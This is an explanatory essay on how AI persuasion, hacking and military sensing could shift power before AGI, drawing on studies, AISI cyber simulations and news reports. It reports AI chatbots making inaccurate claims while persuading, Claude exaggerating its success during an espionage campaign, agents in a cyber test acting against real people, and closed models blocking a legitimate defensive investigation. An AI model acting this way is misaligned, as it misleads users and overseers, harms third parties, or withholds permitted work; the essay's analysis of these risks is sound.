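Kokotajlo argued in a 2020 essay, *Persuasion Tools*, that AI could become very persuasive well before AGI exists. He wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies severe risks from AI, and labelled it speculation.

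### Six kinds of tool

An analyser identifies which messages persuade which people, as political campaigns already do with focus groups and test adverts. A feed selects what people see in a news app or search results. Kokotajlo thought biased selection was a much bigger problem than fake news. It is also harder to notice. Someone who reads ten accurate articles about a war, all chosen because they favour one side, will think she reached her conclusion by herself.

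A persuasion tool could argue with people directly, as a chatbot, or it could coach a user by reading the conversation and advising them on what to write next. A coach could be useful even if it is too clumsy to hold a conversation itself.

His last two tools are more speculative. One is a drug that makes people more suggestible. The other is the "Imperius Curse" (named after a Harry Potter spell), a message that makes its target agree to a request or even change sides. He presumed it would work only on AI systems, because an attacker who steals a copy of a system can keep trying messages on it until one succeeds.

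Kokotajlo expected strong persuasion tools before AGI because persuasion doesn't require general intelligence. Most of the tools he described already existed in weak form, and he expected them to improve along with language models. These models also make it easy to estimate a person's ideology from their writing, and developers can train a system toward anything they can measure. Older propagandists had to guess from late and noisy signals which messages had worked, while software can learn constantly from a whole population. He also saw much room for improvement, since some strategies take many attempts on similar people to get right, and no human gets that much practice.

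He suggested that there might be an overhang in persuasion too. People may have avoided building strong persuasion tools because the work seemed risky and unethical. If building them became cheap enough, one group might go ahead, and richer groups might then copy that group.

### Fewer and stronger ideologies

Kokotajlo thought the most important effect of persuasion tools would be on ideologies. Supporters of an ideology would use the tools to win converts and keep existing members loyal. Large movements have more money and data, so they could build better tools, gain more followers and collect still more data. He predicted a world with fewer ideologies, each more powerful and perhaps more united than today's.

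He thought an analyser that made a group's ideas spread at a 10% higher rate would be "a big deal". The reason is compounding. Suppose two groups are equal except for this advantage, and each new follower goes on to recruit others. After ten rounds, the group with the analyser has about 2.6 times as many new recruits per round as its rival:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

After 20 rounds the ratio is 6.7. If the rival gets the same tool after five rounds, the ratio stays at 1.6 from then on. The calculation assumes that recruits stay committed long enough to recruit others, and that neither group runs out of people to persuade.

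One reader replied that the number of ideologies might stay about the same while each became harder to leave. Kokotajlo accepted that he may have been wrong to emphasise the number. Ideologies that are harder to leave could still do a lot of damage, because people who trust only their own side find it hard to act together in an emergency. The reader gave the example of Covid, when some people refused vaccines and masks partly because they distrusted public health advice.

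Another reader doubted that persuasion was a special problem, since education also makes people better at arguing and few people consider it a threat. Kokotajlo answered that persuasion tools deserve particular attention because they are already arriving and favour the ideologies of those who control the technology platforms.

He expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, leaving society somewhat worse at reasoning together. He gave only a 5% chance that this would matter more than making AI systems safe. But even a small decline would make people slower to notice and solve problems with AI, which would bring the point of no return closer.

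The essay's subtitle is a question about an "AI takeover". A reader pointed out that the essay mostly describes people gaining power over other people, and Kokotajlo agreed that the phrase had been a mistake. He still thought it might fit one unusual case, in which a group kept using a persuasion tool on its own members until the tool in effect determined what they believed.

### What happened with radio and printing

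Kokotajlo supported his forecast by suggesting that the printing press helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped the totalitarian movements of the early twentieth century. Economists have tested versions of both claims.

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas of Germany with and without radio reception, which varied for reasons that had little to do with politics. While the democratic government controlled political news, the Nazis' popularity grew more slowly in areas with radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, pro-Nazi broadcasts reversed this effect before the last competitive election. The reversal took one month, according to an earlier version of the paper.

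Radio therefore helped whoever controlled it, and control changed hands quickly. Later broadcasts helped the Nazis recruit party members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But Adena and colleagues found that the propaganda worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and backfired where anti-Semitism had historically been low.

In Rwanda, the radio station RTLM encouraged violence against the Tutsi minority before and during the genocide of 1994. Hills blocked its signal in some villages. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages with different reception and attributed about 10% of the violence, or an estimated 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. An early draft, which Blattman (2010) describes in *Don't believe in propaganda?*, found that full coverage of a village led to 65% more violence by civilians and 77% more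 organised violence than no coverage.

The broadcasts also affected people who couldn't hear them. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that they caused more militia violence by drawing in neighbouring villages than they did in the villages with reception. An experiment that measures a message's effect only on the person who receives it would miss this.

The political scientist Scott Straus argued that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. As Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* points out, the comparison between villages can't disprove this, because all the villages were in a country where the genocide was already under way. The method also measures who could receive the station rather than who listened, and a household with perfect reception may not have owned a radio.

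The economist Jared Rubin estimated in *Printing and Protestants* (2014) that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Because presses may have gone to richer or more educated cities, which might have turned Protestant anyway, he used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg built his press, to predict which cities got one early. But most Germans couldn't read, and historians such as Robert Scribner have stressed how much the Reformation spread through sermons and conversation. Printing had also existed for more than 60 years before Luther's protest of 1517, so it can't explain the timing by itself.

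These cases support the claim that a new medium can shift power. They are weaker evidence that a persuasion tool could make people believe whatever its owner wants, because the Nazi and Rwandan broadcasts seem to have worked mainly by activating existing hatred.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Early AI persuaders were about as good as people. Huang and Wang combined 121 experiments and found no difference between AI and human communicators in their influence on attitudes and behaviour, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*

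*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how to make AI more persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

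| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
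| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The small gain from personal information is surprising, because many people fear that AI will exploit what it knows about each voter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than generic ones. It found no clear gain from interaction either, which conflicts with the first row of the table. The British result on interaction probably deserves more weight, because its sample was much larger.

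The results gave more support to Kokotajlo's argument about faster feedback. The model that picked replies had been trained on more than 56,000 conversations to recognize which replies changed people's opinions. It raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a strong persuader and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

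The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. They also made more mistakes. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The mistakes themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling another model to make things up gave it no advantage. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pressed for more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

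The researchers estimated that AI using every method combined could move opinions by about 16 points on average and 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

### Chatbots and elections

Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues also tested chatbots during three election campaigns. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the effect of adverts tested in earlier elections. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points toward him.

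In the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because voters there had firmer opinions about the candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

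A shift of 10 points doesn't mean that 10% of voters changed sides, because someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 will probably still vote for the opponent. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) also notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that the researchers didn't measure how anyone voted.

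### AI against champion debaters

AI gives a campaign that already has good human persuaders a new kind of power only if it persuades better, costs less or is available in larger numbers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether it persuades better in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran almost 19,000 text conversations without telling participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The best performers in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

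| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Chose the topics, then did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
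| AI | An instruction to provide information | About 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After using it, they made about 50% more factual claims, but their gain in persuasion was small enough that it could have been chance. Debaters could use the tool only between conversations, so the experiment didn't test a coach like Kokotajlo's, which would advise its user during the conversation.

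The AI won by supplying more information faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. A spoken conversation might impose a similar limit, since reading a 294-word reply aloud takes about two minutes.

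That wouldn't remove all of AI's advantage. Very few people can argue like an international debating champion, and each can talk to only one voter at a time, while an equally good program could talk to a million.

The last experiment measured behaviour as well as opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity or an AI. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The difference is large, but the sums were very small, and people may be harder to persuade when they have more to lose.

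### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their 2026 study again, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

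A single conversation whose effect fades this much is unlikely to give an ideology the compounding growth that worried Kokotajlo. That would take repeated conversations, and nobody yet knows whether they sustain the effect or increase it. But a temporary change can be enough when the decision lasts. Someone who wants to win an election or a referendum needs voters to agree only on voting day. The Nazis had only about a month of favourable broadcasts before Germany's last competitive election.

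### Why influence may be smaller in real life

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us assume. If listeners had believed everything they heard, liars would have exploited them until listening no longer benefited them. He thinks people therefore evolved to judge new claims by what they already believe and how much they trust the speaker. In his view, propaganda mostly succeeds when it tells people what they already want to hear, which fits the finding from Germany that anti-Semitic broadcasts backfired in some places.

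The AI experiments only partly support Mercier. People responded better to facts and evidence than to emotional stories, as he would expect of careful listeners. But they were bad at checking the facts. In the 2026 study, people were about as likely to feel their partner had lied whether many or few of the partner's claims were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People may be good at judging whether a claim sounds plausible but unable to check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

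Getting people to listen is probably a bigger obstacle. The experiments paid participants to discuss politics, while a campaign would have to persuade busy voters to spend 14 minutes with its chatbot. Rand calls this a high bar. Suppose a campaign manages it with 2% of voters, and 5% of those switch sides. Only 0.1% of all voters then switch, which moves the margin between two candidates by 0.2 points:

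0.02 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.002

That would change very few elections, but it would have been more than enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million.

Rival messages could reduce the effect further. Vargiu and Nai point out that in a real campaign, many conflicting messages compete for attention and people can ignore the ones they dislike. If both sides have equally persuasive chatbots, much of their influence may cancel out.

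The main reply on exposure is that AI assistants already have a huge number of users, some of whom talk to them about politics, so an assistant that favours one side doesn't have to attract an audience. Labelling a message as AI-generated also hasn't made it less persuasive in studies so far. Chatbots aren't the only persuasion tool, and about a year after his essay, Kokotajlo doubted that they would ever be the best one. Feeds can reach people who wouldn't agree to a long conversation, so the chatbot experiments can't show how much influence feeds have.

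### Who would gain

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could strengthen those who already have power, because governments, large companies and rich campaigns can most easily get the best systems and put them in front of people. It could also help small charities and activists who can't afford professional persuaders. The 2025 result with a small open-source model makes that more realistic, but a cheap persuasive model is of little use to a group that can't reach an audience.

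The companies that supply AI could gain influence even if everyone has equal access to it. They decide which positions their models will argue for and how the models describe each side of a dispute. For example, if most voters and officials ask the same few assistants whether a law restricting AI companies is a good idea, those companies could affect its chances of passing without running a campaign. People would also find it harder to notice and correct any bias in the answers if they relied on the same assistants to check the news.

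## Could AI hacking shift power before AGI?

An AI company can keep the influence that comes from having the best models only while rivals can't copy them. Kokotajlo's 2020 list includes the possibility that espionage becomes more effective than counter-espionage, as well as the reverse.

Espionage could become easier if AI that finds flaws in software outpaces AI that defends it, or if quantum computers break today's encryption. No AI project could then stay ahead for long, and Kokotajlo thought hackers might even get into nuclear launch facilities. Espionage could become harder if automated defence pulls ahead and new encryption withstands quantum computers. A leading project could then keep its lead more easily, and cyberwar would become less likely.

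Kokotajlo suggested that attackers might have the advantage in the years just before AGI, even if defenders win in the end. A lead in AI would matter most during those years.

### What a thief would gain

The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the billions of numbers that a company adjusts during training. A thief who copies them avoids the cost of training and needs only enough chips to run the model. But the owner keeps improving its models, so a thief who steals only once will fall behind again. Stolen research ideas may stay useful for longer, because the thief can also use them to build later models.

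Theft also changes how developers behave. A company with a secure one-year lead could spend some of that year testing its systems. If it expects a rival to have a copy within a month, it has much less to gain by waiting. But theft also makes it harder for one company or country to gain power over all the others.

### Why better tools may help attackers first

The offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how this balance changes when both sides invest more. They looked at "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the developer doesn't.

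Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker is left with:

usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

The result is the number of flaws the attacker found times the share the defender missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, it changes like this:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
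|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

Better tools for finding software flaws help the attacker until each side can find half the flaws, and then they help the defender. Similarly, a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an invader can go around the shorter one.

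The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that searching for flaws barely helps defenders, because attackers rarely find the same ones. The formula gives the same result when flaws are plentiful. If a system has 10,000 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker can still use an average of 9.99 of its ten. Rescorla's argument fails once defenders can find a large share of the flaws.

In reality, the two sides may not search at random. If they use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. If they found exactly the same flaws and the defender always fixed them in time, the attacker would have none left to exploit, however much it invested. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

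The formula also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Programmers add them all the time, and AI now helps them write much more code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win decisively only if they can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

The average can also make defenders look safer than they are, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If each side finds nine out of ten flaws, there is a 90% chance that the attacker found the one the defender missed. Defenders may have to find nearly every flaw before they are much safer.

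### How quickly AI is learning to hack

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability by the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, as METR does for software.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

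Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't say whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. For most tasks, AISI also relied on experts' estimates of how long people would need.

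AISI also builds simulated company networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. The attack on one of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' tasks.

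AISI then built a harder simulation, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no route left open on purpose. It took five months to design, build and secure. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it in every completed run.

| Simulation | Model | Completed runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
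| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The attacks were also cheap. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that successful runs cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At these prices, money would no longer limit who can attempt such an attack, but access to the model still would.

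OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). It was the first model to get that rating, seven months after OpenAI first treated a model as "High", the level below. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules reserves "Critical" for models that can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy results, reported in cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, support OpenAI's assessment and come from outside the company. But they concern one simulated network, while OpenAI's definition refers to real targets.

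### What the simulations leave out

Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team to notice the attack and respond. It also had no real users or cloud systems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. A set-up mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. The test therefore shows what the models can do once inside a network, but gives little evidence of whether they could get in.

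These gaps matter a lot for the theft of AI models, because a company that guards valuable weights presumably has people watching its network, and a spy who wants lasting access has to avoid them for months. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) stressed that the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

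Other differences between the simulation and the real world could make the result an underestimate. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models did original security research that it had never seen in earlier tests, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models also had no internet access during the runs. AISI tightened its controls on internet access after agents in another cyber test acted against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

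### Attackers and defenders outside the tests

Anthropic said in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its success at times, for example by presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the group had to check its results.

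The account comes from the company whose model the spies used, and outsiders had few technical details to check it against. If it is right, a small team could run far more operations at once than before, even with a model much weaker than Astra. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks have more recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. It is unclear how much AI contributed to each.

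Defenders use language models too. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems built on these models found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost per task was about $152, so searching for flaws has become cheap for both sides.

The formula also assumes that every flaw found gets fixed, and the systems found 11 flaws that they didn't fix. Even when a fix exists, it protects only the users who install it. Suppose an attacker and a defender each find eight of a program's ten flaws, and the defender fixes its eight. The attacker can use 1.6 flaws on average against someone who has installed every fix, but all eight against someone who has installed none.

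Haigh urged organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if nobody can update them. A hospital may be unable to do either. Finding flaws faster could therefore widen the gap between organisations that update their systems quickly and those that can't, even if it helps defenders overall.

### Copying a model without hacking

A company could fix every flaw in its software and still lose its model weights to someone it hired. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, says he is "90% sure" that Chinese spies already work inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Nobody has verified his claim. Coxon wants mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring restrictions like those in the defence industry.

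Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In "distillation", a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. In September 2026, three American security agencies warned that six AI firms based in China had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China rejects such claims.

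Distillation is hard to prevent because a company has to show its model's answers to its customers. If it blocks suspicious accounts, rivals can buy records of conversations from legitimate users, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. A company can protect itself better by keeping its best model away from the public. Counter-espionage therefore gives companies a reason to keep a model secret even when it isn't dangerous.

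### Who gets the strongest tools

OpenAI already limits Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026). The public version refuses advanced requests. A few companies can therefore decide which banks, power suppliers and governments can test their own systems with the strongest tools. These choices also affect who can attack, because a government that receives a model for defence could use it to spy.

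Safeguards on public models can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated the attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents, closed models such as Claude Opus blocked some of the work because it looked like an attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but not Anthropic, urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'.

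The case against open weights is that users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see how they use the model. Anthropic could study the 2025 espionage campaign and ban the accounts because the spies were using its service, but no one could have done that if the spies had used an open-weight model.

Experience with ordinary software tends to support openness, because publishing code and known flaws often helps defenders more than attackers. But *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) cites a tentative conclusion by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe that publishing AI models will favour attackers more as the models become more capable. It also notes that publication helps defenders less when fixes are slow to spread.

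Restricting the strongest models delays wider access by only a few months. AISI estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. With the same lag, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. AISI also thinks one could appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg.

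During those months, the chosen defenders can search for flaws with a better model than most attackers have. That advantage may not last even if closed models keep improving. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that when a technology nears its performance limit, having the best version gives little protection. If both sides can find nearly every flaw, safety depends mostly on how fast defenders install fixes. Britain's intelligence agency GCHQ is building a national cyber defence system that uses AI, but it may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

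## Could AI change war, deterrence and control of the state before AGI?

A government that can break into most of its rival's networks still has to worry about the rival's nuclear weapons. As long as those weapons could survive an attack, they limit what even a far stronger state can demand. AI that removed this limit could shift power more than better hacking or persuasion would. It wouldn't have to be general, because finding the submarines that carry nuclear weapons is a narrow task.

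### How nuclear deterrence works

A country can deter a nuclear attack if its enemies believe it could still destroy some of their cities afterwards. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. It depends on how many weapons would survive, so 20 missiles that nobody can find may deter better than 1,000 in known places.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, explained how countries protect their nuclear weapons. The United States keeps missiles in hardened silos and submarines, and also has bombers. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. Britain relies on submarines alone.

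The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as a second strike, lets a weak country resist a strong one. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

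Fearon argues that even AGI wouldn't change this unless it let a state destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons first, or stop nearly all of them in flight. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add a third possibility, cutting the links between the rival's leaders and their weapons.

### Finding weapons that move

Missile silos don't move, so an attacker needs accuracy more than AI. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, calculates that two American warheads fired at a Russian silo had about a 79% chance of destroying it in 1985 and have about a 96% chance now because of better guidance.

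Mobile launchers are harder to hit because they may have left by the time a warhead arrives. Suppose a launcher keeps driving at 60 kilometres an hour. The area in which it could be grows with the age of the last sighting and the missile's flight time:

area = π × (speed × (age of sighting + flight time))²

| Last sighting | Missile's flight time | Area the launcher could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours ago | 30 minutes | About 140,000 km² |
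| At launch | 30 minutes | About 2,800 km² |
| At launch | 10 minutes | About 310 km² |

AI could help most with the first step. Winter-Levy says the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and software that recognises launchers could search them much faster. The attacker could then bombard a smaller area with fewer warheads. But if the missile takes half an hour to arrive, the attacker would have to bombard a large area even after a perfect sighting, because the launcher could have moved, unless it has stopped or the attacker can predict its route.

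Launcher crews have cheap ways to hide, such as hanging nets over roads, driving faster, moving at night and building decoys. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow Chinese launchers continuously. But he concluded that the launchers still might not survive an attack, because the American arsenal was so large.

Submarines are even harder to find. Radar barely works through seawater, the oceans are full of other noise, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI might combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect a steel hull, and satellite searches for wakes. But covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, most of which can't stay out for long. A defender could also confuse the drones by playing recordings of submarines through underwater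 speakers.

The Cold War shows that submarines aren't always safe. Press says that the United States at times tracked every Soviet submarine, and that the Soviet Union often didn't know how exposed its submarines were. Winter-Levy agrees that the American navy was better at this than people commonly acknowledge, but says it never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. In *Correspondence* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Press and his co-author Keir Lieber had given no valid technical reason to think American submarines were vulnerable.

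Faster science could change this. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), presents a thought experiment in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, while the newest American missile submarines, designed to serve for decades, should still be in service. The scenario assumes that extra research keeps producing better sensors, but physics may limit how far away anyone can detect a quiet submarine.

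### Stopping the missiles, or the order to fire them

A missile defence system has less than 30 minutes to detect an intercontinental missile travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, predict its path and hit it. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but an adversary can disguise its missile tests so that the software learns from misleading data. Decoys are also usually much cheaper than the interceptors fired at them. Winter-Levy cites discussions of an American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

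Press is more impressed by recent progress. New American naval radars are 35 times as sensitive as older ones, so a few ships could protect an area the size of a continent. He expects any shield to be imperfect, but he thinks it could catch the few missiles that survive a first strike.

A country facing a perfect missile shield could deliver its weapons another way. Partly in response to American missile defences, Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can reportedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon also suggests that a state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance.

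An attacker who targeted the command system might not need to find every weapon. The American system has more than 150 smaller systems, including satellites, radars and command posts. The AI models that broke into simulated company networks in 2026 make cyber attacks on such systems easier to imagine, but governments probably protect these networks better than any others. They can keep critical computers off outside networks and use several separate communication channels. Some command bunkers are also about 700 metres underground.

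Even a successful attack on nuclear command systems might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", that was meant to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. An attacker might therefore gain some time from a cyber attack, but would still have to destroy the weapons.

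### What a 95% success rate means

Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If success against one launcher doesn't affect the others, the chance of destroying them all is only about 8%:

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

The attacker needs a far higher success rate before it can expect to destroy everything.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 | Average number that survive |
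|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 95% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 |

Missile defence can make up for some of the shortfall. If each launcher carries one missile and the attacker's defences stop 80% of the surviving missiles, an average of 1% of the original missiles get through. The chance that none arrives rises from 8% to 61%. This supports Press's argument that accuracy, sensing and defences matter more together than separately. But an attacker with the same 61% chance against each of silos, submarines and launchers would stop retaliation from all three only about 23% of the time, which is why Press recommends a varied arsenal.

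These figures assume that failures are independent, and many wouldn't be. If the attacker's software can't recognise a new kind of camouflage, it may miss every launcher that uses it. In an extreme case, the software has a 95% chance of finding all 50 launchers and a 5% chance of finding none. An average of 2.5 launchers still survive, but the attacker is much more likely than with independent failures both to destroy every launcher and to face the whole arsenal.

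An attacker couldn't easily find out beforehand how likely its attack was to succeed. In peacetime it could practise following real submarines and test its missiles, but it couldn't rehearse an attack on all of a rival's weapons at once, or try malware on the rival's real command network without risking a war. Simulations depend on what the attacker already knows, so they may leave out a countermeasure that would defeat it.

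Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon cites, goes further, arguing that it may be impossible for any computer to combine enough sensor data to guarantee a perfect first strike. He also expects AI to improve deception. Press replies that AI is good at finding faint patterns in noisy data, and that even sceptics admit states will become less confident that their weapons can survive.

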